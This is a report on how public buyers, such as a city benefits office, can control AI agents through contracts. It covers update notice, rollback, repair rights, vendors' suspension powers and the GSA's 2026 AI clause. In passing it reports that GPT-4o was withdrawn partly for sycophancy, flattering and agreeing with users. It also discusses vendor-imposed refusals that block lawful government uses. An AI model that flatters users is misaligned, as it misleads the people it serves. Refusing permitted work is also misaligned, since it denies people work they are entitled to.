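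Advance notice of a new version helps only if the office has access to that version and enough time to test it. If staff run the old and new versions on 2,000 past claims and the two disagree on 4% of them, somebody has to read 80 claims, which takes about 27 hours at twenty minutes each. A week's notice might allow enough time to read them but not to fix any problems the reading reveals. The comparison also misses every claim that both versions get wrong, so the office needs some claims with verified answers too. Some public buyers can use a standard clause that sets a notice period, while others have to negotiate one.

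The customer also needs a right to refuse a system or an update. National Law Review recommends acceptance criteria and "go/no-go" decisions before a system enters production, and a city could apply both to each major update. The Review also warns that a change in a model's behaviour may indicate an update that the vendor didn't disclose. The office could check for this by running the same few hundred claims every week. A small difference would be weak evidence of an update, since an agent's answers vary anyway, but a sudden large change would justify calling the vendor.

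The same article lists rollback as a remedy, alongside service credits and redoing the work. If rollback is available only as a remedy, the city may have to prove a breach before using it. A better clause would let the office roll back whenever the new version does worse on the agreed tests. The vendor would have to keep the old weights and the instructions, filters and data formats used with them, because nobody has tested the old model with new instructions.

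Vendors can reasonably object to keeping old versions forever, since each costs money to run and may have security flaws. The parties could agree on a rollback window of, say, ninety days after each update, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The vendor should deliver those fixes separately, so the city doesn't have to accept a new model to close a security hole.

### What the US military learned about repair

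The US military has long owned equipment that it cannot fully repair without the manufacturer. The difficulty is mostly with *technical data*, such as engineering drawings and manuals, and *data rights*, which determine how far the Defense Department may use and share that data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined five weapon programmes in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025).

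The department generally gets unlimited data rights in what the government alone paid to develop, and narrower rights in what a company developed at its own expense. By statute, it also has unlimited rights in data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials told GAO that maintenance often requires the excepted data, so programmes and contractors dispute what the government may have. A city would risk the same dispute if a clause entitled it to all the documents needed to operate the agent, except for confidential information about the model.

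Buyers also gain little from the right to use data until they receive the data in usable form. On the F/A-18 fighter programme, staff checked 5% of the items in each delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. They rejected about 80% of deliveries because the contractor had wrongly marked items as restricted.

All five programmes had to rely on the original supplier for some maintenance, a problem known as *vendor lock*. The navy tried for over a decade to buy the rights to certain F/A-18 radio cables, and its maintainers now take cables from grounded aircraft. A repair contractor refused to replace a broken crane motor on a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, unless the manufacturer attended, which took two and a half weeks. For the Stryker armoured vehicle, the army signed a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. GAO chose programmes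 with known data problems, so their experience is not evidence of how common vendor lock is. But the Defense Department had asked more than 200 programmes about data rights, and half of those that replied reported gaps that hindered competition or in-house maintenance.

The F-35 fighter shows how long the problem can last. As GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) recounts, auditors warned in 2014 that data the programme failed to secure early might be unavailable or unaffordable later. By 2023, the cost of data and slow negotiations with vendors had stopped many planned projects to help military maintainers do more of the work themselves. In 2025, maintainers still could not repair significant corrosion without contractors. In *The F-35 and the Captured State*, POGO, a watchdog group critical of the programme, blames the original contracts, under which Lockheed Martin kept ownership of the design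 details and software code.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. The programme's recovery plan requires about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, but GAO found that it does not address access to technical data. The department had implemented 14 of GAO's 46 recommendations on the aircraft. Missing technical data explain only part of the decline. Scarce spare parts, slow repair depots and years of underinvestment also contributed, and nobody has separated the effect of each.

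A buyer that cannot do the work itself has to pay the contractor to do it well, but it can end up rewarding poor performance. In 2021, the F-35's main contractor could earn part of its incentive fee if the Marine Corps' F-35Bs were fully capable 13% of the time, even though the Marine Corps required 75%.

Officials told GAO that few good options remain once production ends. The government succeeded when it still had something to offer. When the army chose a company to fit a new gun system to the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete data package. Such a package must let a competent manufacturer reproduce the item without the original designer's help. That would be a good test for a software escrow deposit too. With its last order of F/A-18s, the navy negotiated a licence that gives the contractor first refusal on certain work.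 If the contractor declines, the government may give the data to someone else. A city could use the same arrangement for changes to its agent, with a short deadline for the vendor to accept.

The precedent has limits. The military has the aircraft in its own hangars, but a city that buys a hosted agent needs access to the system as well as documents about it. Drawings also explain an aircraft part far better than a list of weights explains a model's decision. Bowne notes that companies have paid for most AI development, so a rule that ties rights to government funding would give public buyers of AI very few rights.

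### The right-to-repair dispute

Reformers in Congress who want to change the default failed to get major right-to-repair provisions into the fiscal 2026 defence policy bill after heavy lobbying by industry. The army then scaled back its request. Defense Daily's *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms* quotes the army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, as saying the service had to be "very narrow" about what it asked for.

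The House Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, adopting an amendment that would make *government-purpose rights* the default for technical data and software delivered under future defence contracts, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026). These rights let the government share material with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to list each item and show that private money paid for it. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that in July the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer complained of "significant" problems from contractors' limits on repair data.

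In mid-November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The House and Senate versions both contained right-to-repair provisions, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House committee's chair, Mike Rogers, doubted that major reforms would survive into the final text.

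Rogers had opposed the amendment in committee, arguing that it would force companies to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon. He predicted that many would leave the market and the rest would charge more. This is partly an argument about incentives, like Grossman and Hart's, since a company that expects rivals to service its product may invest less in designing it. GAO accepts some of this, noting that a programme may pay more or lose bidders if it demands more data than it needs.

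Supporters reply that the government would buy the data at a fair price and that trade secrets would stay protected. Representative Sara Jacobs, a supporter, told the committee that GAO had looked for a case in which the government compromised a contractor's intellectual property and found none. If she is right, that is a good answer to the fear of leaks. But *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) points out that companies also fear losing revenue, which protecting their secrets would not prevent. A manufacturer that sells equipment cheaply because it expects to profit from repairs will raise its price if it loses that profit. The buyer could still be better off, because it would see more of the true cost while several companies were competing for the order.

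For AI, the companies' argument is strongest for base weights and source code, which they reuse for every customer. It is weak for the city's own settings and instructions, and for the records of how the city's agent performed. A buyer with limited bargaining power should concentrate on these three, which are also the parts its staff can realistically work on.

### The risk of making the change

A city that can change its agent also takes on responsibility for the changes. Allens reports that vendors commonly supply AI "as is" and leave customers to bear the risk of any improvements the customers make. If the city has a warranty or an *indemnity* (a promise to cover claims by third parties), the vendor may exclude systems the customer has modified.

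The wording of that exclusion can determine whether the city keeps its warranty after a small edit. Suppose an official edits the instruction for greeting claimants in letters, and a week later the agent starts overpaying rent. If the exclusion covers any modified system, the city may have lost its warranty by changing the greeting. If it covers only faults that the modification caused, the vendor still has to fix the overpayments unless the edit caused them. To check, the vendor could keep an unmodified copy of the system and run the disputed claims through it. If the copy makes the same mistakes, the edit probably didn't cause them. The contract could also list routine changes that never affect the warranty.

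Even with a good contract, some harmful changes will be the city's fault. Suppose the agent gives each claim a fraud score and holds those above 80 for review. After a newspaper story about fraud, a manager lowers the threshold to 60, which takes seconds. If 3% of claims score above 80 and 15% score above 60, five times as many households now wait for their rent money, and the office has no extra staff to review their claims. Testing the new threshold on last month's claims would have shown the manager this. The city should require a test and a second person's approval before anyone changes a live setting, and keep a record of the old value so that staff can restore it. Larger changes also need legal advice, since under EU rules a substantial modification can shift the original provider's duties to whoever makes the modification.

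## When can the vendor stop or change the system on its own?

Even if a city negotiates every right it wants from its vendor, its agent can still be switched off unexpectedly. The vendor may suspend the city's account, or the developer or cloud host may suspend the vendor's. Large AI and cloud companies mostly use standard terms, which they publish online and customers can accept just by using the service. The benefits office may never have read the terms that matter most to it, because its vendor accepted them.

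The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer agreement of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), and two versions of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses. The first OpenAI version is its standard text from May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer standard text took effect on January 1, 2026, so the 2025 column is a guide to OpenAI's usual approach, not its current terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, approved the second version on April 30, 2026.

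| Power | Anthropic | AWS | OpenAI, standard, 2025 | OpenAI, US federal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for breach of terms or policy | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give notice | Yes, if the breach is material, immediately upon notice | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give prior notice | Not among the main grounds, and subject to the government's disputes process |
| Suspend for security | Any risk to its services, same notice | Any risk to its services or a third party, immediately upon notice | In a "security emergency", without prior notice if necessary | The same, but only for as long as reasonably necessary |
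| Stop for legal reasons | If it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service | To comply with the law or a government request | If the law requires it | If the law requires it |
| End the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No general right | No general right |
| Reduce or retire a service | No set notice period | 12 months' notice for important functions, with exceptions | Notice, and a short window for the customer to leave | Only with the government's consent if the reduction is material |
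| Change the terms | 30 days after posting | As soon as it posts them | 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the change material | Material changes need both signatures |

### Grounds for suspension

A vendor can suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic may cut off all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to any of its services, whoever caused the risk, or if serving the customer would materially raise its costs. In theory, a vendor with the right to suspend over costs could suspend the service first and renegotiate the price afterwards. It would soon lose customers that way, but a buyer that can negotiate should still ask to delete the words about cost.

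A customer may also lose service because of someone else's misconduct. Anthropic may suspend a customer if "any User" breaks its usage policy, and users include the customer's own customers. If an integrator serves forty cities through one account and a clerk in one city breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the integrator, and the other thirty-nine cities would lose their agents too. AWS may suspend either the customer or just the offending user. For individual users, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend the account and steps in only if the customer fails to do so promptly. A city can protect itself fairly easily by requiring the integrator to give it a separate account with the developer.

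The federal version of OpenAI's agreement no longer lists breach of policy among the main grounds for suspension, but many breaches would still count as security emergencies. The agreement keeps the broad definition of that term, which includes any use by the customer that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights or liability for OpenAI.

The legal grounds for stopping service differ in how certain the vendor has to be. OpenAI may suspend when the law requires it. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities", and such requests need not be legally binding. A European city that runs its benefits system on an American cloud might reasonably worry most about that phrase.

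Suspensions can also spread down the supply chain. Anthropic may suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts off something it needs to serve them, and AWS may terminate at once if its relationship with a technology partner ends. Suppose the city depends on a vendor, a developer and a cloud host, but has a contract only with the vendor. If each has an independent 2% chance of suspending service in a given year, the city has about a 6% chance ($1 - 0.98^3$) of losing the agent at least once that year.

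Even when a company gives notice, the notice may not reach the benefits office. OpenAI may send notices to the email address on the account, and they count as given when sent. Anthropic's notices count only when the customer receives them, which is better, but in both cases the customer is probably the integrator. The city's contract should therefore require the integrator to forward any warning the same day to an address that someone checks at weekends.

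### Changing or retiring the model

AWS makes the most generous promise about retirement. It gives twelve months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using, unless it must act sooner because of an emergency, a legal duty or an intellectual property dispute. However, AWS may end the whole agreement for any reason on thirty days' notice. The longer period therefore protects a customer when AWS withdraws a product from everyone, but not when AWS drops that customer. A city that must hold a public tender could rarely find a replacement within thirty days.

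In cloud terms filed on the UK government's G-Cloud marketplace, Google (2026) also promises twelve months' notice, unless it replaces the service with a "materially similar" one. This exception makes sense for file storage, but it could remove most of the protection for a language model, because a vendor can plausibly call a newer model materially similar even if the new model decides some housing claims differently. Anthropic's main terms don't promise that any model will remain available for a minimum period, so a customer that needs such a promise has to find one in another document or negotiate it.

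Under its 2025 standard terms, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update that materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, on thirty days' notice. That is very little time to evaluate a new model. In the earlier example, an official would need most of a working week just to read the disputed claims. Leaving could also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment became due when the agreement ended, unless the customer had terminated "for cause". It is not clear that leaving over a reduced service would have qualified.

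A model that is better on average can still be worse at the city's task. OpenAI could argue that such a replacement doesn't reduce the service, in which case even the federal terms would not require consent. A buyer can avoid this argument by ordering a fixed version of the model. The federal terms do at least entitle the customer to a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has contracted for.

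A vendor can withdraw a model within months of releasing it. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew five older models from ChatGPT in February 2026, including GPT-5, which it had introduced in August 2025. Another was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first intended to retire that same August. GPT-4o featured in lawsuits over self-harm and delusions among users, and it scored higher than any other OpenAI model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Withdrawing GPT-4o was a reasonable safety measure, but a buyer who had tested a process around one of the other four models also lost that model in ChatGPT and would have had to test the process again with a new one.

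OpenAI's agreements allow it to change *beta* features, which it is still testing, at any time without notice. Its *Service terms* (2026) also let it remove custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, for any reason and without notice. If a benefits officer has built a GPT to draft letters to claimants, the office should keep a copy of the GPT's instructions elsewhere and should not rely on the GPT to meet a legal deadline.

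### Changing the terms themselves

The vendor may also be able to rewrite the clauses that limit its power. Changes to AWS's terms take effect as soon as AWS posts them, and customers accept them by continuing to use the service. Customers are responsible for checking the website regularly. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists an update on May 18 and another on June 1, which concerned matters such as a postal address in Japan and the Amazon company that contracts with Mexican customers. A city lawyer who kept finding changes this minor would soon stop checking, and could then miss one that matters. Software that compares each new version with the last would help, but someone would still have to read the differences.

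Anthropic gives thirty days' notice of changes to its terms, except for changes prompted by law, which apply immediately. Thirty days is enough time to read a new clause but probably not to replace the system if the clause is unacceptable.

A customer's protection against later changes can depend on how it places its order. Under OpenAI's 2025 standard terms, most later changes did not apply to an order form that both parties had already signed, with exceptions for changes required by law and for features launched after signature. Later changes did apply to purchases made through an automated web page. A city should check whether the current terms still make this distinction, and should ask for a signed order in any case.

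The city's tender documents may not bind the company. AWS's agreement excludes terms in a customer's purchase order and in responses to requests for proposals, and OpenAI's excludes terms in purchase orders. If the benefits office asks for ninety days' notice of suspension in its tender and the winning bidder agrees, the promise may stop being binding when an official accepts the standard terms. The city needs to put the promise in a signed document that takes precedence over those terms.

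In both OpenAI versions, terms for particular services rank above the main agreement, so they can override a concession the buyer negotiated there. The buyer should therefore make sure that no service term contradicts the concession, or put it in the order form, which ranks highest.

### How a vendor stops a system in practice

The simplest way for the vendor to stop the system is to close the account or revoke its keys. If the city's agent calls a hosted model, the provider's servers then reject its requests, usually within moments. The rest of the agent may keep running on the city's machines, and what it does next depends on how the integrator programmed it. A well-designed agent leaves each claim in a queue and alerts staff, but a badly designed one might mark the claim as failed and send the claimant a rejection. The city can test this before launch by revoking a test key while the agent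 is halfway through a claim.

Closing an account can also cut the city off from its files. AWS normally keeps a former customer's content for thirty days after termination and lets the customer retrieve it if all bills are paid. It does not promise this when it terminates for cause, because of a government request, or because it has lost a technology partner, so a customer that did nothing wrong could lose the guarantee. The city should regularly copy its records to a place that neither AWS nor the vendor controls.

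Software installed on the buyer's own machines may include a *licence check*. The program contacts the vendor's server or reads an expiry date in a stored file, and it stops or loses some functions if the licence is no longer valid. Many programs allow a grace period in case the network fails. If the program checks once a day and keeps running through seven days of failed checks, the buyer has about a week to react when the vendor's server goes down. The buyer may have no time to react if the server replies that the vendor has cancelled the licence.

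A vendor may have the right to stop installed software but no technical means of doing so. OpenAI's service terms let it end the licence for software on a customer's systems by written notice, after which the customer must delete every copy. The terms don't describe a mechanism that would force the customer to comply. But customers may use the software only with OpenAI's services, so in many cases OpenAI could make it useless by closing the account.

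Vendors use *remote updates* to repair faults, but an update can also change or disable a function. AWS's service terms let it apply upgrades and patches. AWS promises only reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance in advance, and emergencies are exempt. On equipment that the buyer owns, the vendor often signs each update digitally, and the machine rejects any update without a valid signature. This keeps out intruders but also prevents the buyer from installing its own repair. The buyer may be able to block all updates, but would then miss security fixes. Testing each update on a spare machine first is safer, if the vendor allows it.

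A *remote lock* is code already inside the machine that disables it when the vendor sends a command or when the machine detects a condition, such as a certain date or an unfamiliar replacement part. A lock can be useful if someone steals the machine. It is more worrying when the buyer doesn't know it exists, because a lockout may look like an ordinary fault. Disconnecting the machine from every network, including any mobile connection the manufacturer installed, shows which functions depend on outside contact. It won't reveal a lock triggered by a date, so the buyer also needs a warranty that the vendor has disclosed every such mechanism.

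### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how little a supplier may owe its customers. A US government order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore global access for nineteen days.

If Anthropic's current published terms also applied in June, its right to suspend foreign users was fairly clear, even though it disputed the government's grounds. Its right to suspend an American company with only American staff was less clear, because the order did not prohibit serving them. Anthropic could have argued that it could not know who was using the account, or that checking every user would have materially raised its costs, which is a separate ground for suspension.

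Either way, Anthropic would have had to make reasonable efforts to notify customers in writing and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause ended. It would not have been liable for lost data, lost profits or any other consequence of the suspension. A customer that paid by usage would not have incurred fees while it couldn't reach the model, but one that had paid in advance would have needed a refund clause in its own order to get its money back.

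An integrator that had promised a city 99% uptime would have broken that promise, since nineteen days is about 5% of a year, and would have had no claim against Anthropic for the loss. Integrators that understand this will exclude failures by the developer from their uptime promises. The city can accept that exclusion for damages, but it should still be able to stop paying after a stated number of days and to end the contract if the outage continues. It could also require the integrator to keep the agent able to run on at least one other model.

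### Who should decide, and who should pay

The best argument for letting vendors stop a system is that they sometimes see danger first. If a thief steals the city's key at two in the morning and uses it to attack other organisations, the benefits office has nobody on duty, but the provider may recognise the pattern from other customers' accounts. Giving notice before cutting off access could warn the thief. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model can also protect every customer at once by withdrawing it, including those that would never have noticed the fault. If vendors needed each customer's consent to act, they would contain such problems slowly, if at all.

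The vendor decides whether to suspend the system, but the customer bears most of the losses. Anthropic excludes liability for suspensions, and AWS excludes it for unavailability. AWS may also bill for charges incurred while the customer is suspended, and gives no service credits for that time. Mayer Brown recommends nearly the opposite, that whoever makes the decision should bear more of the risk. A provider that wrongly suspends a benefits agent loses some fees and perhaps a customer, but one that fails to stop an attack may face lawsuits. Providers therefore have a reason to suspend in doubtful cases, without accounting for the harm to tenants waiting for rent money. The Pentagon had a similar concern about vendors interfering with military systems, which became part of its dispute with Anthropic.

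If vendors had to pay for every mistaken suspension, they might hesitate to suspend a system during a real attack. It seems fairer to limit how they use the power. In both versions of its agreement, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep a security suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the problem. For the city's agent, a narrow suspension might block one stolen key while still letting staff read their files.

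Under the federal version, OpenAI must also keep performing the contract until a dispute is resolved, and must comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. It is debatable how this fits with the right to suspend in an emergency, but OpenAI would presumably suspend the service first, and the officer could then order OpenAI to restore it. Anthropic's standard terms require a customer to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before starting arbitration, unless the customer asks a court for an urgent order. An agent suspended by mistake could stay off for all 45 days.

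A single city has much less leverage than the US government, but it can still cite the federal text as evidence that a large developer has accepted such limits, and ask its integrator for some of them. The most useful are probably a phone call to a named official before any non-urgent suspension and a human review within a day of an urgent one.

No clause removes the dependency completely, because a court order or bankruptcy can stop a service regardless of the contract. A standby model from a second developer helps, as long as staff test it regularly on real claims and it runs on a different cloud host from the first.

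## What do the standard clauses for public buyers say about control?

A government that buys for hundreds of agencies can write its terms once and put them in every contract. The strongest example for AI is clause 552.239-7001 of the GSA's acquisition regulation. GSA issued three versions of it in 2026, and the differences between them indicate which control rights vendors resisted and which the government kept.

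### How the GSA clause took effect

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, the same week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned that vendors would have 60 days to accept it or lose their place on the Schedule. After many objections, GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. It issued the final text on September 28. The clause came into force on October 19 (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

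The final text is a *class deviation*, an authorised departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. GSA could adopt it before the formal rulemaking that will follow. A memo by GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains how such deviations work. Contracting officers must use the new text in solicitations issued after the effective date. They may also add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something in return. An agency that signed an AI contract in the summer of 2026 therefore does not gain these rights automatically.

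The clause may reach beyond federal agencies. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, and US law lets cities and states order information technology from the Schedule. A US city that bought its benefits agent this way might get the clause without negotiating for it. Any other city can copy the wording, but its vendor can refuse it.

The table compares the terms that changed most visibly between the versions. The information on the June draft comes mainly from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The information on the final text comes from Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Will's report for the news site FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

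| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A language model will process government data | The government is buying a system with a language model as a "material feature", and government data go directly into the model or come out of it |
| The government's licence | For "any lawful Government purpose" | Narrower, without that grant | A licence to use the model |
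| Suspension by the government | "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | The same words | "at any time" |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every supplier of the AI system | Four companion clauses, one for each role in the supply chain | The contractor passes terms to subcontractors that handle government data |
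| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs without a cap, for breach of the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Capped, and the contractor first gets notice and a chance to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### The right to suspend

The March draft put the right to suspend under the heading "Non-Compliance" and tied it to performance issues. A contractor could have argued that an agency needed evidence of poor performance before it could use the right. An agency that suspected an intruder was controlling its AI agent would have had to call this a performance issue, even if the agent was otherwise working normally. The words "at any time" remove the contractor's argument and let the government decide when the suspension ends.

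But this is only a right to suspend *use*, and a buyer can usually stop using a hosted service anyway. The main benefit is that the vendor can't treat the suspension as a breach. The March draft didn't require the contractor to stop whatever was already running on its own servers, cancel pending actions or list unfinished work. It also didn't address fees. Neither Will nor MeriTalk describes a term on any of these matters in the final text.

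Federal agencies can also terminate for convenience, because the final clause supplements the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, which already include that right. An agency therefore need not keep paying for a suspended system until the contract expires. A city that copies the GSA wording into its own contract may not have that right and should add it.

The right also belongs to "the Government", which leaves open who may use it. Contracting officers normally act for an agency, but the person monitoring the AI agent is seldom a contracting officer. The agency should therefore authorise the duty manager in writing to use the right.

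The decommissioning term could discourage an agency from leaving a contract quickly and quietly, because the agency recovers decommissioning costs only if it terminates for cause, which requires it to establish a breach. Even then, it can recover at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The March draft had no cap, but it covered only breaches of the Unbiased AI Principles, which concerned truthfulness and political neutrality. An agency that terminated because the system leaked personal data would have recovered nothing under it.

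### The means to intervene

In March, GSA wanted the contractor to provide "a means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability. The final text requires only "commercially reasonable means" "for the contracted use case", according to MeriTalk. This weakens the buyer's position considerably, because if an agency asks for a button that pauses only payments, the vendor can reply that no competitor offers one and that building it would cost too much. Some agent platforms can only stop every agent at once, so market practice may set a low standard.

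The wording of the final text is also a problem because it places this duty on "the LLM" (the large language model), while an agent's useful controls are usually in the program around the model. A court would probably read the sentence sensibly, but an agency should not rely on that. It can use the order to name the controls it needs, including the power to revoke each credential.

The final text is more precise about records. A system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several steps must summarise the steps it records and make the summary available through an *API* (an interface for other programs) and an audit trail, and also on screen if it has a user interface. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. This limit is realistic, but a system that records very little will have little to summarise. The March draft was stricter, requiring a rationale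 for each decision to route a request to a particular model, and links to the sources the system retrieved.

GSA also dropped government ownership of logs. The March draft counted logs as government data, but the final text excludes logs and metadata from the outputs that the government owns, as Mondaq points out. The contractor must preserve records for 90 days after an incident that affects government data, but it isn't clear that this would cover an agent that misreads a benefit rule and underpays a thousand tenants. An agency that wants to investigate ordinary mistakes should require the contractor to keep the logs for a stated period and provide them on request.

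### Who decides which uses are acceptable

The March draft made the licence irrevocable for the duration of the contract and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause also prevailed over the vendor's terms. Together, these provisions would have prevented a contractor from using an acceptable use policy to restrict a lawful government use. They would have had less effect on a security suspension, because the vendor could argue that it was protecting the service from an attack rather than applying a policy about how the government may use it.

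The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. Baker Botts concludes that the ban on refusals targeted system instructions, safety filters and restrictions on particular uses. On that reading, a vendor that blocked a type of request with a filter would have had to remove the filter, but one that had trained its model to decline the same request could have left the model unchanged.

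Baker Botts also sees a conflict within the draft. Vendors sometimes make a model refuse questions on a subject because they know its answers are unreliable. If they remove the refusal, the model may give wrong answers and breach the clause's separate requirement to be truthful. An agency could resolve many of these cases by asking for a warning instead of a refusal, but the draft didn't provide for that.

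A refusal is also a small halt that the vendor decided on in advance. Banning refusals gives that decision to the agency. This is reasonable where the agency knows more about the use than the vendor does, as when an investigator has to analyse violent threats. It is riskier where nobody in the agency reviews what staff ask the system to do, because the vendor's filter may then be the only check.

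PSC, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in June, although Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) found that the "no refusals" requirement remained. Neither Will's report on the final text nor Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions the requirement, but that does not show that GSA removed it. An agency whose work depends on whether the requirement applies should settle the point in the order.

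### Notice of changes

The clause gives the government more rights to hear about changes than to prevent them.

| Event | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor plans to add or replace a model | 30 days' notice of a material change to the AI systems it has disclosed | 30 days' written notice |
| A change weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying the change | Notice within 7 days |
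| The developer retires a model | "Reasonable effort" to provide the old and new models side by side for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's own notice, and "best efforts" to provide the successor |

The last row matters most for an agency that has built a process around one model. Under the final text, the contractor's deadline runs from the developer's notice, so the agency's time to prepare depends on how much notice the developer gives. If a developer announces on Monday, June 1, that it will retire a model on July 1, the contractor may wait until June 8 to tell the agency, which then has 23 days to test a replacement. If the developer gives only a week's notice, the contractor can meet its deadline by telling the agency on the day the model is retired.

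GSA's March wording was better for the buyer on this point because it set a period for comparing the two models. But it required only reasonable effort, so a fixed version guaranteed by the developer would protect the agency more.

The seven-day notice may arrive after a harmful change is live. Under the March wording, the seven days began only when the contractor identified the change, which favoured contractors that did little testing. The agency's own tests are therefore more useful than the notice. All three versions dealt with bias and accuracy in some form, and the final text lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. An agency could run the same set of cases every night and suspend use the next morning if the results got worse.

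The March draft also let the government keep its test cases and methods secret. Baker Botts objects that a vendor could lose the use of its system without seeing the results or being able to challenge the method. Secrecy helps keep vendors from tuning their systems to the tests, but it also keeps them from seeing the mistakes they need to fix. The agency could keep one set of cases private to measure performance and share another to help the vendor make repairs.

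None of this gives the agency a right to reject an update or go back to an earlier version. The March draft contained neither right, and Will, Legal 500 and MeriTalk don't mention either in describing the final text. An agency that dislikes a new model can suspend it, but would then have no system to use.

### The power to have the system altered

The March draft required a formal channel through which the government could "request system modifications or enhancements", but it did not require the contractor to make them. Under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, both sides must agree to any change in writing.

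The draft went much further on new AI directives. If the government asked, the contractor would have had to make commercial efforts to implement those from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, "to the maximum extent possible". The government could have changed what it expected of a system during a contract by issuing a memo, and few private customers have a comparable power.

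This power becomes more sensitive when the changes concern political content. The March and June drafts required systems to follow "Unbiased AI Principles", including a ban on favouring "ideological dogmas". The final text instead requires reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective. A second FedScoop report, Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually.

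Others were less satisfied. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left an official a little room to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than before. Their concern is plausible because the right to suspend no longer requires a reason. An official who dislikes a system's answers on a political subject could suspend it until the vendor changes them. But being able to suspend a system without giving a reason is useful in an emergency, so the better safeguard may be to require officials to record their reason afterwards.

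Under the final text, the government owns what the contractor develops specifically for it, while the contractor keeps the base model and its own existing materials. According to Mondaq, those materials now expressly include configurations, workflows and scripts that the contractor uses for several customers, even if it improves them during the contract. An integrator that adapts its usual instructions for an agency could therefore claim to own the instructions that determine how the agent behaves. The agency should get at least the right to edit those instructions and keep a copy.

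Legal 500 notes that when the contract ends, contractors must permanently delete custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The rule protects government data that the weights may contain. But an agency that forgets to give this direction may lose a model it owns, along with the search indexes built from its documents.

### The small integrator in the middle

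A government clause binds the company that signs it. Baker Botts describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the Schedule. The tool runs on a developer's model, which the company accesses through an API under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause.

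Suppose the developer's policy forbids one of the department's uses. The clause prevails over the developer's terms between the department and the small company, but the developer hasn't agreed to it and can still suspend the company's account. The department is then left with a tool that doesn't work and a claim against the small company, which has broken its federal contract by obeying its supplier. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) similarly warned that contractors might have no realistic way to make an AI provider comply.

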